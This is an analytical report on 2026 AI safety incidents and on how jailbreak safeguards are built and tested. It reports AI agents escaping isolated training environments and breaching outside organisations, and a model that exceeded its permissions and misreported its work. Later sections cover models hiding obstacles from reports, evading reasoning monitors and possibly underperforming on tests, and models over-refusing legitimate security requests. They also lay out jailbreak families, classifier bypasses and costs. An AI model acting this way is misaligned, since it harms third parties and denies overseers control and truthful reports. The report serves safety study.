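OpenAI's new monitoring faced a real incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline and contacted a public chatbot. This time OpenAI detected the problem itself. An alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection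 was much better than in July, but isolation had failed again.

Even a response that slow would have left more than a day to spare in July, but a more capable model might need much less time to do damage.

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured. The tests dated back to April and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the earliest may have gone undisclosed for more than three months. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

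After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its models' past activity for other incidents. It found attempts to get into systems belonging to the United Nations and the Australian government, Asianet Newsable reports. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the Australian case, an experimental model accessed a health system database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). When a company finds an intrusion in old records, the system's owner is warned late, and until then an agency that holds health records may have had no reason to check what an intruder had seen.

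### How long the stops lasted

OpenAI held back training or releases five times between July and November.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | Duration | What it did before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Tightened isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August | Set stricter requirements for the training environment |
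| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | 7 August to 3 September | Strengthened refusals, misuse protections and monitoring |
| Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | The agent that got online on 20 September | 11 days | Cut internet access, attacked its own defences and fixed flaws |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Never released | Released a successor on 17 November |

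OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under its own framework's rule for models at the Critical level. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it two days later.

OpenAI based its case for the release partly on tests of whether Astra would stay within its instructions. It gave models the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra went after them in none.

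The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a different result, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In the institute's simulations, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

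These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests used different tasks, and a model can learn to avoid misbehaving in one kind of test without learning to avoid it in general. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and the institute's result suggests that this claim depends on the choice of test.

The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The company set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection. But in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the vulnerabilities and resumed work on 1 October, blocking internet access during frontier training.

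OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Outsiders who doubted the new protections therefore had no chance to object beforehand.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

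OpenAI halted its most advanced training for two weeks and then for 11 days, and it still released two flagship models that autumn. Evidently a short pause to fix a known fault is practical for a company acting alone. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is futile is stronger when nobody knows how to fix the problem and a pause might last for years. No company has yet had to decide whether to pause in that situation.

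OpenAI proposed a firmer rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and says it is still working on the framework.

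### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model had exceeded its permissions without checking back and had used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It had also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Earlier models tended to give up when a task became hard, and OpenAI had trained GPT-6.1 Astra to be more persistent. The new model was also more willing to push past its limits. Because the fault came from persistence, which customers want, it is likely to return.

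Shelving the model had a commercial cost. The news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, on the same day Anthropic released a new model. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The decision may have been a safety judgement, a legal precaution or both.

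GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic was days from its stock market debut.

OpenAI described its clearance process the next day in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model moves from research in a sandbox to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to release to customers, and it needs a safety review before each move. Reviewers consider whether its training, monitoring and containment are together sufficient for what it can do. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which is the kind of noncommittal wording that SaferAI marks companies down for.

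Some of the results that OpenAI published with the release were worse than before. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report on the new Astra and a smaller model called Sol. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks fell during development, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

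Misreporting its work was one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, and a related fault got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, but the quoted findings don't show whether it is, because they compare it with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. Ziosi and colleagues worry about this habit of comparing each model with the last one released.

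OpenAI relied partly on restrictions around the model. It expanded monitoring for unauthorised actions and planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a small, separately approved group. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the bad results plainly but doubts that the precautions would be enough when they mattered most. He thinks similar scores on alignment tests mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

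OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports some evidence against the view that models behave well only when watched. In a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. OpenAI accepts, however, that recognising a test can distort a model's results in either direction.

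Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. OpenAI found very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects the model recognised some tests and performed below its ability on them. The evaluators may also have measured different skills. Either way, a safety review that depends on such scores can pass a model that is more dangerous than they indicate.

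### Two readings of the same year

On one reading, the controls failed repeatedly. OpenAI's models escaped in July, and another escaped in September after the company had spent weeks hardening its systems. OpenAI's own agents then found weaknesses almost everywhere they looked, and outside reviewers found more. Anthropic, which both sets of reviewers rank first for risk management, did not stop its models from breaking into three organisations.

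The other reading is that the gates worked when companies used them. OpenAI took a week to recognise its part in the July attack but detected the September escape in 15 minutes. It stopped training, found weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and gave up a flagship release at an awkward moment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the model's launch that the company must be willing to withhold further scaling when it lacks confidence in safety. OpenAI paused training again within the month.

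Both readings can be partly right, because most of the failures were in containment, while most of the successes were decisions to stop after someone had noticed a problem. The important question for the future is whether developers will make those decisions reliably. The most useful evidence would be the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, along with the pass mark and the date OpenAI set it. If GPT-6.2 Astra met a pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, the gate worked as intended. If OpenAI set or moved the pass mark after seeing the results, the seven weeks were only a delay.

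OpenAI now monitors far more of its models' activity than it did in July, so it will find more incidents even if its models misbehave no more often. A rate under the same monitoring, such as escapes per thousand training runs, would therefore be more informative than a count of incidents. Other useful figures would be the time between an alert and the end of the run, and the share of models that safety reviews reject. One shelved model out of two candidates suggests a demanding review, while one out of fifty might mean that the review catches only the most obvious failures.

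Outsiders would have to check much of this. METR and Redwood could return to see whether the patches work, and other evaluators could run tests that are new to the models. It also matters who finds the next escape by an OpenAI agent. In July the victim raised the alarm, and in September OpenAI's own monitors did. If a victim is again the first to report an attack, the improvement in September will look like luck.

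## How safeguards are built and why they give way

OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not test those safeguards. Better evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers know what protected the model and roughly how hard the attackers tried. Most of these experiments test refusal training or safety classifiers.

### Two reasons refusal training fails

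According to The Indian Express, developers hope that a model trained to decline thousands of harmful requests will learn to recognise others. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why this often fails.

One reason safeguards give way is that a model's training has competing aims. The model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a request that makes refusing look like disobedience or an implausible continuation of the text. The model then sometimes complies. Larger models have the same problem, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards.

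The other reason safeguards fail is that refusal training covers fewer forms of request than the model can understand. A model learns language from a large and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. If a harmful request takes a form those examples didn't cover, the model may understand and answer it. More capable models can be more vulnerable to this. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in a certain encoding, while GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied.

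"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested about 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. The most effective method against GPT-4 raised its compliance to 94%, and a different method was most effective against Claude, at 84%. For each model, every request succeeded with at least one method.

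They also tested their explanation by changing only the part of an attack meant to set the model's aims against each other. One attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, and another's from 25% to zero. This is good evidence that the conflict matters, but the researchers could not inspect how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two reasons a prominent hypothesis and says the causes are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the hypothesis, using the second reason to explain why a model might resist several attacks separately but fail when someone combines them.

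*Explained*, Kumari's guide to jailbreaks, describes several broad families of attack. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who is free of the usual rules. In disguise, the attacker keeps the meaning of a request but changes its wording or form so that the safeguards don't recognise it. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and works up to the harmful one over several exchanges.

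Training a model to resist one type of jailbreak does little to protect it against others. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4, but it was still vulnerable to the other types of attack. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy have since got past the controls of 31 AI systems by changing the literary style of their requests, and no developer can list every style in advance.

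### From a written policy to a classifier

A classifier has only one task, so it does not have to balance refusing against being helpful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two that a team at Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The team began with a written policy, which it called a constitution. The policy lists kinds of content to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content matters as much as the other, because a classifier trained only on forbidden material tends to block anything that resembles it.

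Next, a model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests from contractors. Because the examples are synthetic, a developer that learns of a new danger can update the policy and generate more training data without waiting for real attacks.

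The team then fine-tuned two language models on these examples to serve as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the answer stops.

The output classifier has to work from an unfinished answer, so it makes an estimate, *p*ₜ, after each token *t*. Early in training, each estimate counts separately. Later, training shifts towards the highest estimate so far, max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ), because in real use a single estimate above the cut-off ends the answer and the system can't undo that.

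### What happened when people attacked it

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that standard. When an answer needed the full detail, no attacker got more than six, even across all of their reports.

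However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A company cannot sell a product that refuses nearly half of what people ask, so the result showed that strong protection was possible but left open whether a commercial product could include it.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues, however, reason that building a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker as good as their best red-teamer has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a trained chemist who needed help with only two steps would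 have a 36% chance of getting both answers. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know a good deal.

The team's next version needed much less computing power and refused fewer ordinary requests. In a test with thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% got past Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% got through when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic, so the rate of wrongful blocking depends heavily on how many subjects the policy covers.

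In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online and invited the public to jailbreak it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The classifiers held for five days. Over the next two days, four entrants got past them on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real attack it could patch them and investigate the accounts that kept setting them off. These points are fair, but a well-funded group could spend far longer than a week and would not report what it found.

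The public test deserves more weight than the 4.4% figure, which came from a fixed collection of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that looked strong against fixed tests.

### The 2026 system

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the question and the answer. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in terms that could be understood only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes these attacks and the system Anthropic built in response.

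The jailbreaks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A jailbroken model may therefore give poor advice, but the large difference between the two jailbreaks' scores suggests that someone could find one that does less damage to the model's abilities.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheaper one screens everything and passes on whatever seems suspicious, and only the expensive one can trigger a refusal. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some computing time but doesn't bother the user.

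They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

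In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted combination of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. OpenAI is also developing classifiers that read a model's internal signals and can interrupt an answer, according to Kumari.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

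| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design's clearest gain is its lower running cost, about one-fortieth that of the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

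The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, a drop of 87%. But the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for comparison. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. But if the new system were no better and flaws turned up at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The red-teamers, rewards and questions also varied between designs.

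No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the previous design either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up nothing therefore sets a lower bound on the effort an attacker needs, and that bound depends on who took part.

Anthropic says that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

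### Why most blocked requests are innocent

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the rest. That is 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful.

This classifier would be accurate by most standards, but harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones would produce far more wrongful blocks than correct ones. If the developer cut wrongful blocks to 0.05% of harmless requests, about one blocked request in 50 would be harmful. For half of blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

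A developer therefore can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. If it banned every account after a single block, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent.

The developer can widen its safety margin by lowering the cut-off. Suppose this catches the hundredth harmful request but doubles wrongful blocks to 1%, which means blocking another 50,000 harmless requests. If each wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the change is worthwhile only if the extra harmful request would have caused more than $50,000 of expected damage. Serious help towards a biological weapon could easily exceed that, but a slightly better phishing email probably would not, especially if the sender could have written it without the model.

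Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If people doing security work sent 100,000 of the 10 million requests and received half of the original 50,000 wrongful blocks, they would lose one request in four, compared with an average of one in 200 across all users.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests made to three AI models by student teams in a US competition, who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none about reading logs.

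Words such as "exploit" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%, but a list of such words predicted refusals poorly. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them much better, so the models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a defender who asks how an attack works is asking something close to what an attacker would ask.

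The study is limited because it tested models from 2024, measured only their own refusals and not those of separate classifiers, and counted vague answers as refusals. Today's rates could be quite different, though newer models and classifiers face the same difficulty.

In the competition, models refused defenders' requests more often when they mentioned authorisation (21.8% against 11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

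Elsewhere, the same claim has worked for attackers. Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, found that criminals often got help from AI tools just by saying they were allowed to do what they were doing, according to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. The two findings concern different models and tasks, but both suggest that claims of permission are a weak safeguard, because anyone can type one and a model that sees only the text cannot check it. Accepting these claims helps criminals, but rejecting them also denies help to honest defenders. Checking identity at the account level is more promising, though the Frontier Model Forum describes how credentials can be forged and small organisations excluded.

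Some developers choose not to fix a known weakness in their safeguards. The Indian Express reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to get Claude to attack a network, and that the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. Anthropic made the opposite choice with its Claude Fable 5 model, making the safeguards more cautious and accepting more false alarms in routine coding.

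Attackers can exploit over-blocking. Russian state hackers put a request for help with a nuclear weapon inside malware, apparently so that AI tools would refuse to analyse the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026).

Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard is triggered. If a block is visible, an honest user can see what went wrong, but an attacker can try variations until one gets through. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against helping people develop advanced AI models. In a statement reproduced by Willison, it said that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, so hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. After users complained, Anthropic made these safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off.

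### When several layers fail at once

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers use several. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, an attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If all three miss the same attacks, an attack gets past them 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. The rate for real systems falls somewhere in between.

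Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts from their first contest. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, probably because the attackers had distorted their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were often useless. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%, stopping about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%. The output classifier then stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks, which brought the rate to 0.5%.

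Layers tend to fail together when they rely on the same information. Two classifiers trained on the same examples and given the same text are likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and two separate classifiers on similar material, but found that the probe's scores tracked the small classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' scores tracked each other.

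 Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did, and it cost less.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that evading several unrelated signals at once is harder than evading a stronger version of one signal. Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are also harder to manipulate than its words. That is plausible, but the comparison between probes and classifiers used recorded attacks whose writers were not trying to fool a probe. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the finished system are a better test of the claim.

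Wei and colleagues argue that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a weaker one may not detect a disguised request that the model can interpret. This conflicts with developers' wish to save money by using small classifiers. A probe partly avoids this conflict because it uses the protected model's own processing.

Layers can also share a fault that has nothing to do with AI. In Anthropic's first contest, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier.

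Account monitoring differs most from the other layers because it looks at behaviour over time. The red-teamers needed tens of thousands of attempts for each serious flaw they found, and a real attacker who made that many would be conspicuous. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express that bypassing one layer "doesn’t bypass the others", and the company caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers by monitoring their use of Claude. But developers have to watch an enormous volume of activity, and they are reluctant to bar legitimate customers. An attacker can also avoid making all those conspicuous attempts by buying a working jailbreak from someone else.

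### Open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can get around all of these layers. Removing the refusal training used to take some skill. The Indian Express describes a tool called Heretic that does it with very little effort, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says people can now do it from a phone.

The safeguards on a hosted model can deny an attacker only that model's advantage over the best open-weight one. Blocking misuse may prevent a great deal of harm if the hosted model is far better at finding software flaws, but attackers will mostly switch to a free model if it can do the same job.

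This also affects how much over-blocking is justified. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose tools that never refuse, while defenders in large organisations usually have to use approved ones. As open-weight models catch up on a given task, refusing it does less to stop attackers but hinders defenders as much as before. A margin of over-blocking that made sense when a hosted model was well ahead may need to be narrower a year later, although by then the developer will probably have released a stronger model that justifies the wide margin again.

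## What outside testers find when they attack deployed models

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic, which tested its own products. Outsiders can run the same attacks on several companies' models, and they have less reason to hope the attacks fail. By the end of 2026, a government institute, a nonprofit and a security start-up had each published results from such tests. The results seem to conflict, since the institute has broken every system it has tried, while the nonprofit could not break two of the four it tried.

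### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. When it tests safeguards, it works with the developers. Its staff pose as attackers, try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids, and help fix the weaknesses they find.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

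Finding these jailbreaks has become harder on the best-defended models. The institute tried to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. On one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the other, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, a difference the institute reports as "40x".

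That ratio comes from only two systems, which the institute does not name, and it compares looking up a known jailbreak with inventing a new one. If somebody published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, at least until the developer patched it. Seven hours is only about one working day for one specialist, although the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

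Progress has also been uneven. Biology is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found it much easier to get harmful answers on others. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, while other models took experts many hours to jailbreak. The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much work a company has done on its defences and which of its products get the best ones. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to block without annoying customers.

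More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute used data from a public attack contest to compare models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language that the weaker system monitoring it cannot.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the institute's September 2026 simulations with GPT-6 Astra, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. FAR.AI's 2026 tests of commercial models provide better evidence on whether safeguards kept improving.

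### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The testers attacked the models through the same programming interfaces that paying customers use, so the companies' filters were running.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that would be dangerous to answer even if the asker showed no sign of bad intent. Two specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical and openly state a harmful aim.

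To build attacks, the team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All these attacks were static. Some included a follow-up message, but the team had written it in advance.

Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests for four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

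| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

About three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok and nearly half worked on Gemini, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the expert's attacks and the random ones had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both tended to do best on the same combinations. Skill therefore seems to have helped the expert exploit the same weak points more reliably rather than find new ones.

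Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Ten of the expert's biology attacks had worked on Grok 4.3, the previous version, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. These results fit the UK institute's finding that biology is better defended than most other subjects.

The team also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave real help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

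Claude and GPT seem to have achieved their perfect records in different ways. Anthropic's system blocked every one of these plain requests before Fable 5 began to answer. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but few of the chemical or explosives requests, so Sol itself must have refused most of the rest.

The leaderboard has no harmless requests in it, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5, so some of that model's advantage over Grok and Gemini may have come from stricter safeguards that also block legitimate requests, and the leaderboard can't show how much.

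The test conditions differed slightly, although FAR.AI describes them as identical. The team tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models, with a shorter maximum answer length. It also ran the first screening of Fable 5 and Sol with less reasoning time than the models allow. Timm and colleagues think more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this probably put Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks, at a disadvantage.

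### What $58 buys

The $58 figure for Grok is the team's spending on random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it works reliably. Many of the 63 may be small variations on one idea.

Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. They imagine an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless it works on at least half, and checks the survivors on up to 103 requests in total. The expected cost is:

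cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the eight-request screen, *N* is the number of combinations, *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, and *R* is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, and one in 50 passes both tests. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tries about 50 of them, which costs about $44. If near-duplicates double the search, the cost is about $88.

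On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. An attacker who skipped the screen and fully tested every combination would pay several times as much. The models rank in the same order under every setting the team tried, but the dollar amounts vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok in cyber, where the second estimate gives $206.

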